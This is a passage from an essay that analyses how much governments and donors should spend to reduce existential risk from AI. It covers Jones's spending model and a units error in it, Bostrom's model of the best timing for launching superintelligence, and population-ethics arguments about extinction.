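Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. The second factor is the risk that remains, which he puts at 1%. The third is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing $10 million by the average American's annual consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. His quick estimate of the share of GDP to spend is the product of the three factors, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

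In the full model, each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, rather than a fixed amount, and spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. In Jones's baseline, spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even on this pessimistic assumption, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations that counted only the interests of people now alive, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs widely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

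### An error in the units

The baseline result can't be right by Jones's own figures. In his model, half of the risk can be removed, and he values removing all of that half at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes two thirds of that half. This reduction is worth about 40% of one year's GDP, so the typical person in the model is paying about four times what it is worth.

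The mistake is in the units. The model's period lasts ten years, so an income of 1 stands for ten years' income. A life worth 180 years of consumption should therefore enter the equation as 18, but Jones enters it as 180 (which he separately lowers somewhat because people will be older when the risk arrives). This gives lives ten times too much weight relative to consumption.

Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so we can read the corrected answers from results Jones already gives. He finds that the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is 0.1%, which becomes the answer for his baseline risk of 1%. He finds that it is 8.3% of GDP a year when the risk is 0.5%, which becomes the answer for a risk of 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. With the correction, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. None of the main simulations had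 a risk above 2%, and many had a value of life or an effectiveness below the baseline, so the best amount would be zero in most of them.

At a 1% risk, the corrected answer depends on whether the model counts future people, whom Jones meant to leave out. With the units corrected, the version that counts only existing people recommends spending nothing. His other version, which gives some weight to one future generation the size of the present population, recommends about 5% of GDP a year.

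The quick estimate still justifies spending on safety, but less of it. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of $10 million per life, it supports spending up to about $1,000 per person. This is 1.8% of one year's consumption, but it has to cover the whole period. For 340 million Americans over ten years, it comes to $34 billion a year, or $170 billion a year at a 5% risk. Jones ended a talk in August 2025 with the more modest claim that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. The formula gives about that much per year at a 3% risk.

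### From small risks to the death of everyone

Both calculations take the price people pay to avoid small risks and apply it to a catastrophe, but people can't pay the same rate to avoid large risks. A worker who gives up $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death doesn't have $10 million to avoid certain death. This is a minor problem for Shulman and Thornley, because their cautious package lowers each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade, or roughly 0.5 in 10,000 a year, which is similar to the risks economists study. Jones's baseline programme removes about six times as much risk, though his model partly allows for the problem by making each dollar of consumption more valuable as people have fewer left.

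It is less clear that people value preventing extinction at the sum of the values of their separate lives. Chevalier's *Existential AI risk* (2025), a published comment on Jones, tests this against US spending on asteroid defence. The programme for finding and deflecting asteroids cost about $3 billion, on a generous count. Chevalier guesses that it halved the risk of an impact that would destroy the country, cutting it by 12 in a million over ten years. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 lives saved in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million.

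If Americans value protection from extinction at $0.75 million per life, the cautious estimate of the $400 billion package's benefit falls from $646 billion to about $69 billion, and the package fails the cost-benefit test. On the less cautious estimate, it narrowly passes. The AI component would need to lower the risk by about 0.014 percentage points, or 1/70 of Ord's estimate for the decade.

But a budget is poor evidence of what citizens want. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of adults put asteroid defence at the top of NASA's priorities and only 9% thought NASA should not do it at all. Voters may find it hard to judge whether the government is spending enough against a risk of a few in a million, and harder still with AI, where experts disagree about the probability. Chevalier also points out that a country which pays for asteroid defence protects other countries for free, so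 each has a reason to wait for the others. This incentive could explain low spending even among people who value their lives at the full $10 million. It doesn't undermine the calculations for the United States, which count only benefits to Americans.

Lashkari, in another comment on Jones, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. For a presentist it is, so adding up the lives is the correct method. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is a further loss will find the total too low.

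### What the money buys

How much a given sum reduces the risk matters far more. Jones's assumption about this is very different from Shulman and Thornley's, and the estimates for donors in the previous section also rest on very different assumptions. The table converts each assumption into the cost of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points, using an American GDP of $31 trillion. The comparison is rough because some estimates cover only AI and others include other catastrophes.

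| Assumption | Cost of a cut of 0.1 points |
|---|---|
| Lifland, using the guess by 80,000 Hours | $3 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, less cautious | $80 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $400 billion |
| Lewis | $1 trillion |
| Jones, baseline | $12 trillion |

The highest figure is about 4,000 times the lowest. Reasonable disagreement about the value of a life or the discount rate could not change the answer that much. If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $517 billion to living Americans, only Lewis's and Jones's assumptions fail the test.

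Jones's figure is an average over a very large programme, so it may be a poor guide to what the first few billion dollars would achieve. A better test for a $10 billion programme is his quick estimate of effectiveness, in which early spending achieves much more than late spending. Another $1 billion a year from the government would add just over half to the $1.85 billion that philanthropic funders expect to spend in 2026. At an effectiveness of 0.01, it would remove about 0.43% of the risk. On Ord's estimate for the decade, that would cut the risk by 0.0045 percentage points, three times the 0.0015 needed. On the sceptical estimate, the cut would be about 0.0011 points, and the programme would narrowly fail the test.

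The 0.01 is a guess, which Jones prints with a question mark. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* is a forum post calling for a more than thousandfold increase in spending, based on Jones's results. A reader raised the same complaint there, asking how much each dollar reduces the risk, and added that many people who work on the problem accuse one another of making it worse. If some spending raises the risk, for example by helping companies build more capable systems sooner, then spending could on average reduce the risk much less than the best projects do, or even increase it.

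Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes much larger effects than Jones. In Gan's model, an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise have received in that period, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Gan presents these numbers as the consequences of a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. Giving up an entire year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk in Jones's model, while a much smaller sacrifice removes about a third or more in Gan's.

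Lashkari raises the possibility of using a more cautious rule when nobody knows the probabilities, which is to choose the policy that does best on the worst plausible assumptions. This rule favours spending more when applied to the size of the risk, because the worst plausible risk is high, but it favours spending nothing when applied to effectiveness, because the worst plausible assumption is that the money achieves nothing. Caution alone therefore can't determine the size of the budget.

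### Whether fear of extinction makes people act

Even if the spending is worthwhile, people who learn about the danger may not support it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that awareness of extinction risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. They derive this result from a theoretical model and do not test anyone's behaviour.

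In the model, each person has a fixed chance of dying every year, and humanity has a fixed chance of going extinct. Selfish people discount the future for both risks, since either event would stop them from enjoying it. People who care about their descendants discount the future less for their own risk of death, because their children will still be there to benefit. But extinction would end the family line too, so people who think it is more likely value future benefits less, however much they care about their descendants.

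The effect occurs in the model, but whether it weakens the case for prevention depends on how prevention changes the risk. Suppose a selfish person would expect to live 40 more years if there were no extinction risk. A programme that permanently lowers the annual risk by 0.01 percentage points adds about 48 days to this person's expected life if the risk starts at 0.25% a year, but 30 days if it starts at 1%, so the greater danger reduces the incentive. If the programme instead removes one hundredth of the risk, the gain is 12 days at the lower starting risk and 30 at the higher. Money spent on alignment could work in either way, and the estimates by Lewis and 80,000 Hours assume that it removes a fraction of the risk.

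Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to the paradox. People who believe a measure will work also expect the risk to fall, so they can support it without becoming more impatient. This exception covers most of what an advocate of alignment would ask a government to fund. The paradox better explains why frightened people might neglect other long-term projects, or safety research they have no confidence in. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity as a whole would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction.

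### Does totalism ask for too much?

These calculations support the most modest reading of "top priority", on which alignment passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They don't show that it is the best use of the next dollar. On the cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package saves about 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, far more than it costs to save a life with nets, although nets could never absorb that much money. But Shulman and Thornley argue that the package would save American lives more cheaply than many transport and environmental rules do. The calculations also don't support the claim that nothing else could matter as much, since under a cost-benefit test the government should stop spending once the next measure costs more than it is worth.

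Shulman and Thornley see this stopping point as an advantage over the argument from the size of the future, which they say "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a minuscule cut in the risk justifies extreme sacrifices by people now alive. A government acting on this premise might cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, or to pay researchers large salaries to abandon any slightly dangerous technology, and voters would soon remove it. They therefore advise longtermists to ask governments only for what passes a cost-benefit test, and to limit projects that mainly help future people, such as refuges, to what citizens are willing to pay for on moral grounds.

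They also claim that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strictly longtermist policy. The best measures pass the ordinary test anyway, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose a dangerous pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10% chance of destroying civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other afterward removes only a quarter of a point.

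This explains why returns fall, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate the gap that would remain. For a maximizing totalist, closing even a tiny gap would be worth more than everything the government saved by stopping. So their advice to a maximizing totalist has to rest on what voters will accept and on respect for voters' preferences.

Ord, whose risk estimates they use, rejects the charge that longtermism demands too much sacrifice. He argues that believing people matter equally whenever they live doesn't require vast sacrifices, any more than believing they matter equally wherever they live does. A moral theory can limit how much anyone must give up for others, and can set a stricter limit on what a government may force people to give up. Uncertainty about which moral theory is right may also restrain a longtermist. Ord adds that people can regard extinction as especially bad for reasons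 unrelated to the number of future lives, such as a duty not to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 generations.

Shulman and Thornley had criticized only the argument from the size of the future. Their side replied to Ord that other longtermist arguments may well avoid overshooting, but that those arguments don't specify how large a cut in risk a government should demand for each billion dollars. This seems right, and so does Ord's main point, because a totalist can reject the duty to maximize. But once a limit on sacrifice determines the budget, the budget no longer depends on how many people might live in the Virgo Supercluster.

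The reply also leaves open whether regulators would accept such an analysis. Shulman and Thornley recommend cost-benefit analysis partly because American regulators already use it. But in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on lives saved when it sets new clean air rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said its past estimates of the benefits were too uncertain. W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for valuing health risks, told Newsday that dropping these values would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation. An agency that considers deaths from air pollution too uncertain to count is unlikely to accept an estimate of the deaths that alignment research might prevent.

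Ord's spending proposals are moderate. He would first raise the world's spending on existential risk a hundredfold, from less than 0.001% of world income, and might eventually raise it to 1%. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States about $40 billion a year, or 0.13% of GDP. Governments could therefore increase their spending a great deal before having to decide whether future generations justify spending more.

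## How long to delay superintelligence if only existing people count

The calculations for donors and governments count the ordinary remaining lifespan that people alive today would lose in a catastrophe, but leave out what they might gain if advanced AI goes well. Bostrom's 2003 paper mentioned the hope of a much longer life but didn't calculate how much haste it would justify. Bostrom calculates this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

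Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in practically every field. Bostrom assumes it could develop medicine that restores the old and sick to youthful health. About 170,000 people die every day, so people would also die during a delay. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. He counts only the length and quality of the lives of people now alive, and leaves future generations for separate work.

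### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, everyone's risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

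If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The general version uses the annual risk of death before the launch (*m₀*) and after it (*m₁*), and the quality of a year of life before (*q₀*) and after (*q₁*). Launching now is better than never launching if

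*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)*

If life after the launch were twice as good as it is now, the limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%. The 97% limit comes from comparing a launch with never launching, on these assumptions, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk when waiting could lower it.

### What a year of waiting costs

Suppose that a launch today has a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Launching now gives each person an 80% chance of the long life. If the launch is delayed by a year, it is 82% likely to succeed, but 2.5% of people have died of ordinary causes by then, so the average person's chance is still almost exactly 80%.

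If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. About a fifth of the people alive at the start die during the wait, but the average person's chance of reaching the long life rises from 50% to 64%. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting a year lowers this chance of a long life from 95% to 93%, so it is better to launch at once.

In Bostrom's formula, *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research lowers it (0.105 for a tenth a year):

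*best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]*

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The table shows, under his model, how fast research must progress for any delay to be worthwhile, and how long a delay would be worth accepting if it removed all of the risk.

| Risk if launched today | Slowest progress that justifies any delay | Longest delay worth accepting for complete safety |
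|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% of the remaining risk a year | 2.5 months |
| 5% | 37% a year | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 20% a year | 4.3 years |
| 20% | 9% a year | 9 years |
| 50% | 2.3% a year | 29 years |

The second row matches the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although the survey didn't ask about a launch today. Someone who accepts that figure and Bostrom's medical assumptions should refuse to wait three years, even if waiting would guarantee safety.

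Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon makes the risk low, while slow progress reduces it too little to justify waiting unless the risk is extreme. Long delays make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years (Bostrom's table has 14.3, apparently a misprint).

### Discounting, quality and the value of later years

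Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements. The delays below are his, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

| What the model counts | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best delay: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
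| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | none |
| The same, with each extra year worth less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference to the best length of delay. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years of present life, while an ordinary life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of the long life people could gain much more than the value of the ordinary life they would risk, which favors waiting. Doubling the quality of life after the launch partly offsets this effect. If quality rises enough, discounting favors launching earlier, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

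The last refinement allows for caution, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom uses a typical value from health economics, by which the worth of a life rises with the 0.74th power of its (discounted, quality-adjusted) length. Someone with these preferences is only mildly cautious, and would refuse the coin toss but accept the same gamble if the chance of winning were just over 60%.

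Even in this fullest version, the best policy for existing people is to launch while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 21%. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, the best time is when it reaches 48%.

### A pause at the end

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to be fairly slow until superintelligence is technically possible, because until then researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He therefore divides the time before full deployment into two phases, one before the capability exists and one of deliberate waiting after it does.

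In his main scenarios, research in the second phase removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. This removes 30% of the risk in under four months and nearly half of it in 1.3 years. If the capability existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, and 1.3 years at 20% or 50%.

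These recommendations depend heavily on the assumed schedule. The pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and, for a starting risk of 80%, 6.3 years all end exactly when assumed periods of fast research end. Bostrom has a plausible reason to expect a burst of progress, but no measurement of its length. If the burst lasted three years, the best pause would often be longer.

The burst also makes it attractive to reach the capability sooner. Bostrom sums up the strategy of getting there quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and research removes 5% of it a year in the meantime. If the developers could skip those five years, the model implies that they should do so, then pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

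He also considers safety tests for a system whose risk is unknown. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the test results instead of setting a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, because good results justify an earlier launch. Existing people gain in both cases, but only if the developers are willing to act on a bad result.

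### The same premise makes alignment worth more

If a catastrophe would take 40 years of life from each person, cutting its probability by one percentage point adds 0.4 expected years per person. If it would take 1,400 years, the same cut adds 14. Life extension therefore increases the value of making a launch safer, though critics and supporters of Bostrom's paper have mostly discussed what it implies for delay. The table shows both effects for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, with no discounting of future years of life.

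| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Value per person of one percentage point less risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years (no gain) | 0.4 years | never launch |
| 60 years | 0.6 years | 10.8 years |
| 200 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 14 years | 8 months |

Anyone who cites the 1,400 years as a reason to hurry should therefore also want far more alignment research. With a starting risk of 50%, raising the rate of alignment progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the best delay from 9.4 to 3.9 years and raises the average person's chance of reaching the long life from 64% to 88%.

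Life extension multiplies the value of malaria nets as well as alignment, because a child whom a net saves this year may also live to receive the new medicine. It therefore doesn't make alignment 35 times better than nets. At a 5% risk and with a launch soon, $1 billion spent on alignment would have to lower the risk by about 0.0023 percentage points to match the nets, compared with 0.0024 without life extension. Nets do lose the small advantage they had because children have more ordinary years ahead of them. Alignment gains much more relative to programmes that improve lives without saving them, such as schooling.

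Life extension would also raise the value of a percentage point by less for a government that discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a percentage point is worth 0.18 discounted years per person without life extension and 0.33 with it, which is slightly less than double.

Safer technology may also lead people to launch sooner without making the launch itself any safer. Suppose that a breakthrough cuts today's risk from 50% to 25%, and research still removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best launch date for existing people moves from 9.4 years away to 2.8, and the risk on that date is 19% either way. They benefit because fewer of them die while waiting. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) similarly warned that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational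 gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors should accept even more. A presentist has reason to fund alignment even if it only brings the launch forward, while someone who also cares about future generations would want some of the gains to go into making the launch safer.

### The old, the young and the "full cup"

The best launch date for the average person isn't the best for everyone. If the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 13 years for someone with 60 years left to live and about four months for someone with ten. People who are poor or ill also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

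Many policymakers give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, a principle that philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this principle favours an earlier launch, although he does not calculate how much earlier. People in poor countries have less time to wait, because their average remaining life expectancy is shorter than in rich countries even though their populations are younger.

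One could object that old people are fortunate because they have already had a long life. Bostrom replies by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a certain drug. The drug would let either of them live to 50, but there is only one dose. The 10-year-old does not seem to have the stronger claim to it. Bostrom suggests that people are unfortunate when their total lifespan is short.

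On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, by contrast, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. A successful launch is then worth much less, apart from any improvement in quality of life, and the young have the most to lose from a failed one. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify a much longer delay, but he rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. In a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

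That study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that a person's 900th year would be worth as much as their 40th, since nobody has lived anywhere near that long. The view that a few extra decades would be plenty roughly corresponds to the 60-year row of the table above, where the best delay is almost 11 years.

### If AI brings wealth instead of long life

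Radical life extension is the most speculative premise in Bostrom's argument. Charles Jones, whose later model of safety spending appeared in the previous section, used a model in 2024 to study how much risk people should accept for economic growth alone. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, explains and extends this 2024 model.

In the simplest version, society can switch on an AI that raises income by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The planner chooses how long to leave it on, and income stops growing afterward. The best moment to stop comes when

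*value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk*

Americans currently value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. If the risk is 1% a year, the right side is 10, so they should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 5, and they should never switch it on.

The time to the stopping point depends on how much satisfaction people get from extra wealth. If each doubling of income adds almost as much satisfaction as the last, people should run the AI for 37 years, with a total extinction risk of about 31%. Under a common alternative in which satisfaction levels off, the formula gives 4.5 years and a risk of about 4%. Jones also assumed that only AI makes people richer. When Houlden added ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the AI period, the optimal run fell from 37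 years to 15.

Wealth alone therefore justifies large gambles only for people who still value more of it however much they have. Longer life is different because people would be risking years of life to gain more years, and Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

Houlden also tested a six-month pause before an AI that would bring 30% growth and a 1% annual risk, assuming the pause would remove 5% or 10% of that risk. The pause made people slightly worse off in most versions, by up to about 0.4% of the value of the future, but 3.3% better off in the most favourable version. Houlden then calculated the best length of pause, and reported in 2025 that an error in the code had hidden some cases in which a pause was worthwhile.

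### Objections to the surgery comparison

In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, is a safer route to long life. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to AI, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly. In the paper he models a cure for ageing that arrives before superintelligence is launched. With a starting risk of 50%, the cure lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 15 years if the discount rate is 1.5%. He gives no probability for such a cure, so the main tables in effect assume that it won't come.

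Doubts about timing matter less than doubts about whether the new medicine would work at all or reach most of the world. If it took ten years to reach people after a successful launch, they could still expect about 1,100 more years on average. Doubts about its effectiveness or reach move the calculation toward the upper rows of the life-expectancy table, where waiting is far more valuable.

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and that AI might make the world easier to understand. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the separate analysis he had postponed.

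The wish for humanity to survive would have to be strong to change the result. If the risk is 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay without that wish is zero. With no discounting, waiting becomes worthwhile only for someone who values humanity's survival as much as about 4,700 more years of their own life. With a 3% discount rate, the figure is about 100 discounted years, which is five or six times the value of an ordinary remaining lifespan. Many parents might care that much, but there is little evidence either way. One participant cited work by Schubert and colleagues in which subjects did not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

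Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the choice of moral premise determines the answer, and he thought it sociopathic to be indifferent to extinction as long as people now alive do well. Bostrom replied that he regards the premise as one component of a more plausible moral view, not as a complete view. He also thinks that voters and governments act on something even narrower, since they care little about foreigners. Habryka answered that giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none.

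Habryka is right that the answer depends heavily on the premise that only existing people count. Bostrom notes that his probability of extinction could also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. His model therefore treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in five, although only the first could end humanity. But the answer also depends on other assumptions. In the life-expectancy table, the best delay ranges from eight months to forever under the same moral view.

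The surgery comparison is weakest on who decides, because patients choose their own operations, whereas a few companies or governments would be choosing for everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches. Bostrom replied to Kulveit, who had raised a related point, that one can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't justify a developer acting on it. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. If so, they disagree with Bostrom's model about their own interests, and it would be paternalistic to overrule them.

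### Short pauses and long bans

The table gives the model's results for pauses of lengths that companies and governments might realistically adopt. It shows how much each pause must lower the risk to leave the average person no worse off, again counting years of life without discounting.

| Delay to the launch | Cut needed if the risk is 5% | Cut needed if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.09 points | 0.07 points |
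| Three months | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Six months | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |
| One year | 2.3 points | 1.9 points |

To be worthwhile for existing people, a three-month delay has to remove about an eighth of the risk if the risk is 5%, but only a fortieth if it is 20%. These thresholds apply to delays in the arrival of superintelligence. When one company pauses a training run while its competitors continue, the arrival date may barely change, so the pause harms existing people much less and may still give researchers time to find a fault.

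Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer spends its technical lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the present lead is a few months. That might be enough for the first burst of safety research in his scenarios, which lasts 3.6 months, but not for the 1.3-year delay that is best in his model at a 20% risk. A longer pause would require the competitors, or their governments, to agree. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle.

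Bostrom is more wary of open-ended moratoriums. If one came too early, people might be unwilling to pause later, when a pause would do more good. A moratorium might also push the work into military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the ban ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, which is nearly as bad as a failed launch for someone who counts on life extension. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are, and he concedes that calls for a pause might also do good by drawing money into safety research.

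In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban of unlimited duration. They regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Under Bostrom's model, a presentist who shared that belief should wait a long time. With a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 35 years, or 97 with a 3% discount rate, and if research makes no progress it is best never to launch. A presentist can therefore favour a long ban without caring about future generations, but only if they believe that the danger is far greater than the 5% in the 2023 survey or that superintelligence would do little to lengthen life.

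## Views on which bad lives count and additional good lives do not

A presentist ignores both future misery and future happiness, and few people who reject totalism would go that far. Most people think a couple who knew their child would live in constant agony would have a strong reason not to conceive it, but that a couple who decline to have a happy child do nothing wrong. The procreation asymmetry captures both judgments. It seems to imply that an AI catastrophe that ended all life would have one very large benefit, because it would prevent every miserable life the future would have contained.

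### Holtug's argument for extinction

In 2004, the philosopher Nils Holtug described a case in which the last few people on Earth can either have children and carry on the human race or let it die out. They would be equally happy either way. If they carry on, billions of people will eventually exist, and a few of them will surely be miserable. Holtug reasons that this misery counts against carrying on, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing", so the asymmetry implies that it would be better to let humanity end.

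The argument holds even if only a tiny share of future people would be miserable. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future and one in a million of them would be miserable, 10 billion people would have miserable lives, more than are alive today.

Critics treat this result as a reason to reject the asymmetry. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, crediting Christopher Meacham, replies that thinking about extinction brings in irrelevant intuitions about the value of species, cultures and knowledge. This reply may defend the asymmetry, but it does not show that Holtug's conclusion is false.

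### Greedy neutrality

In Holtug's argument, an extra happy life adds zero to the total. The same is true in the table of rival views at the start, where the asymmetry scores 1,000 with or without ten extra people at 30. Mogensen (2021) argues in *Do not go gentle* that treating extra happy lives this way is a mistake.

Suppose one person has a well-being of 5, and we could add a second person at either 5 or 6. If adding a good life left the value exactly the same, both larger populations would be exactly as good as the smaller one, and so as good as each other. But adding the second person at 6 rather than 5 is better for that person and worse for nobody. Defenders of the asymmetry should therefore say that the outcomes with and without an added good life are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

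The philosopher John Broome showed in 2005 that this kind of neutrality has a surprising consequence. Each row of the table lists people's well-being in three outcomes, with a dash for someone who never exists.

| What happens besides adding good lives | No extra people | Intermediate outcome | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing person loses | 5, – | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| A miserable life begins | 5, –, – | 5, 1, 1 | 5, −1, 5 |
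| An existing person gains | 5, – | 5, 5 | 6, 1 |

In the top row, the final outcome is better than the intermediate one, because the same two people exist in both and their well-being is higher in total and more equal. The intermediate outcome is not worse than the starting point, which has no extra people, since it only adds a good life. So the final outcome can't be worse than the starting point either. Yet it differs from the starting point by one bad change, the existing person's loss, and one neutral change, the new life. A bad change combined with a neutral one therefore need not make the outcome worse. Broome calls such neutrality "greedy", because it can swallow up bad things.

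Mogensen uses the middle row to answer Holtug. The intermediate outcome only adds good lives, so it isn't worse than adding nobody. Moving from there to the final outcome lowers one person's welfare by 2 and raises another's by 4, which seems to be an improvement. So adding one miserable person and one happy person isn't worse than adding neither, and Holtug's conclusion does not follow from the asymmetry.

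People may dispute the trade-off, in which one person's gain makes up for pushing another into a life not worth living. Mogensen claims only that accepting it is plausible and consistent with the asymmetry. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness for others can make up for a miserable life will reject it, and Holtug's argument still works against that person. Broome has a different objection. He finds it compelling that combining something bad with something neutral gives a bad result, and therefore concludes that adding good lives is not neutral.

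Mogensen says the same mistake undermines David Benatar's argument that being born always harms the person born. Benatar holds that the pain in a life counts against starting it while the pleasure doesn't count in favour, but he also accepts that a life without any pain is no worse than never existing. If a life with a blissful period and a slightly painful one (5, −1) is better than a painless life with two mildly pleasant periods (1, 1), then it can't be worse than never existing.

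Greedy neutrality does not block every argument from the asymmetry to extinction. Christopher Belshaw argues that the reasons behind the asymmetry make it wrong to create even people whose lives would be worth living. If he is right, new good lives are not neutral, so they cannot cancel anything. McMahan (2024) responds to Belshaw in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*.

### The same greed works against survival

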